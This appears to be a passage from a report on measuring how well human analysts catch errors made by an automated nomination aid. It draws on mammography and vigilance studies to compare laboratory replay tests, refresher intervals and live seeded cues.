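*The "laboratory" effect* (2008), however, found that nine experienced radiologists did significantly better on average in the clinic than when they later reread the same mammograms in a laboratory. Their performance also varied less from one radiologist to another in the clinic. Some people may take a test less seriously than real work, particularly at the end of a long watch.

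A test that reproduces the job poorly can also lower scores. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) note in *Screening Mammography* that readers in two earlier studies did better in the clinic, where they had extra images or computer aids that the test lacked. Their own study is close to the proposed replay. Ten Australian readers each re-read 200 cases they had reported in the previous five years. On a scale from 0 to 1, their decisions agreed with their original reports at 0.72 to 0.73 when the test included patients' earlier mammograms, and at 0.69 when it did not. Five other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at 0.77, so the best replays came close to the practical limit for agreement.

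Readers in this study tended to find more cancers in the test than they had at work, though not significantly more. Soh and colleagues suspect that test conditions inflate detection. But the researchers had aimed to include equal numbers of cancers that each reader had found and missed at work, which set the original detection rate near 50%. Readers who had missed some cancers through bad luck would probably have found more the second time even if test conditions had no effect. An analyst retested on past mistakes would probably improve for the same reason.

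It is less clear how well test scores identify the people who do best at work. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, matched the test results of 447 British breast-screening readers to three years of their real work. Readers with high cancer detection at work scored significantly higher on the test than those who were weak on both detection and false alarms. However, the reported statistics imply that readers' real-life performance group explained only about 4% of the variation in test scores.

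*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* found a stronger link among 41 readers. Those who detected more cancers in a test also had larger increases in their real detection rates (a correlation of 0.69). But readers who cleared fewer healthy cases also improved more, so a greater readiness to report cancer may explain part of the result.

Where people take a test may matter less than whether they know it is a test. *Radiologist Self-training* compared the results of 335 Australian radiologists who read test sets at workshops or at their own clinics, and found no significant overall difference. An analyst could therefore probably take the test at a familiar desk with little effect on the score, but the score would probably still not measure ordinary work.

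### How often to repeat a refresher

The alertness that comes from being watched seems to fade within minutes or hours. In Klehe and Anderson's study, students spent less of their time on the task after the experimenter's visit than before it. Boredom probably explains some of that fall, but the visit had no lasting benefit.

The effect of practice can last somewhat longer. Becker and colleagues gave some participants a block of 50 practice displays halfway through a letter search. Half of the displays contained a target, and participants received feedback after each one. The block improved detection of rare targets about as much as scattering practice displays throughout the task, but the researchers measured the benefit only within the same session. In earlier experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect of such a block carried over into later blocks.

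Feedback on ordinary work may then undo the gain from a refresher. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only if they received feedback on their answers. Most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. An analyst who returns from a refresher and keeps learning that the aid was right may relax again for the same reason.

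Training to reduce cognitive bias can still have an effect months later. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, reviewed 12 studies that tested people at least two weeks after training. The training mostly used games or videos about common biases. Most of the games still had an effect at follow-up, in several studies after 8 or 12 weeks. In one study, the advantage of playing a game twice rather than once was clear only after 12 weeks.

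However, none of the 12 studies examined automation bias, and only one tested whether people applied the training in a different context. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions. A quarterly refresher is therefore a reasonable starting point for keeping knowledge fresh, but expecting it to keep analysts alert for three months would be optimistic.

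A force with 100 offices could find a better interval by randomly assigning each office to monthly or quarterly sessions and auditing how many real errors each group catches. If alertness fades as quickly as the laboratory results suggest, a few altered cases at the start of each watch might work better than a long session every quarter. These warm-ups would also avoid testing people who are tired and want to go home.

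### What 320 responses a year can show

Eight analysts who each face ten altered cases a quarter produce 320 responses a year. The table compares this with one live seeded cue per analyst per month. The assumptions are that each case takes three minutes and that analysts differ as much as the airport screeners did in their first six months.

| | Quarterly replay | Live seeding |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to errors each year | 320 | 96 |
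| 95% interval if the team catches 80% | 75% to 84% | 71% to 87% |
| Time needed for individual scores with a reliability of 0.7 | 2.3 years | Almost 8 years |
| Data needed to detect a fall from 80% to 60% | One session before and one after | About 20 months of testing |
| Analysts' time each year | 64 hours | About 5 hours |
| False cues in the live queue each year | None | 96 |

The replay takes far more of the analysts' time, but live seeding needs other staff. An observer who watches each live cue for up to 30 minutes could spend 48 hours a year doing so, and approving the cues and securing the injection path would take additional time.

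Preparing the cases could take more work than any other part of the replay. If a tester needs an hour to alter each case, 320 different cases would take 320 hours. Giving all eight analysts the same ten cases each quarter would cut this to 40 hours, but the year's results would then depend on only 40 errors, and the first analysts to finish could warn the others. Individual scores would be imprecise either way. If an analyst catches 32 of 40 errors in a year, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 64% to 91%.

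The more serious limitation is that a precise replay score may say little about ordinary work. An analyst's live catch rate depends on two things:

live catch rate = share of wrong nominations checked × share of errors caught when checking

Suppose two analysts each catch 80% of errors when they check. On watch, one checks every nomination and catches 80% of errors, while the other checks half and catches 40%. In a replay, both will probably check everything and score 80%. The replay measures their ability to catch errors but not their daily willingness to look for them.

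This makes a poor score more informative than a good one. An analyst who tries hard and still catches only 40% of errors is unlikely to do better on an ordinary night, so the commander can arrange training without waiting for a bad strike. But an analyst who scores 90% may still approve nominations without reading them on ordinary nights.

Computer records can help fill the gap. If an analyst scores 80% in replays but opens the imagery for only half of the nominations on watch, a first estimate of the live catch rate is 40%. This assumes that the analyst studies every image they open and is no more likely to open one when the nomination is wrong. If the office's audits show a much lower catch rate for real errors, the analyst is probably opening images without studying them.
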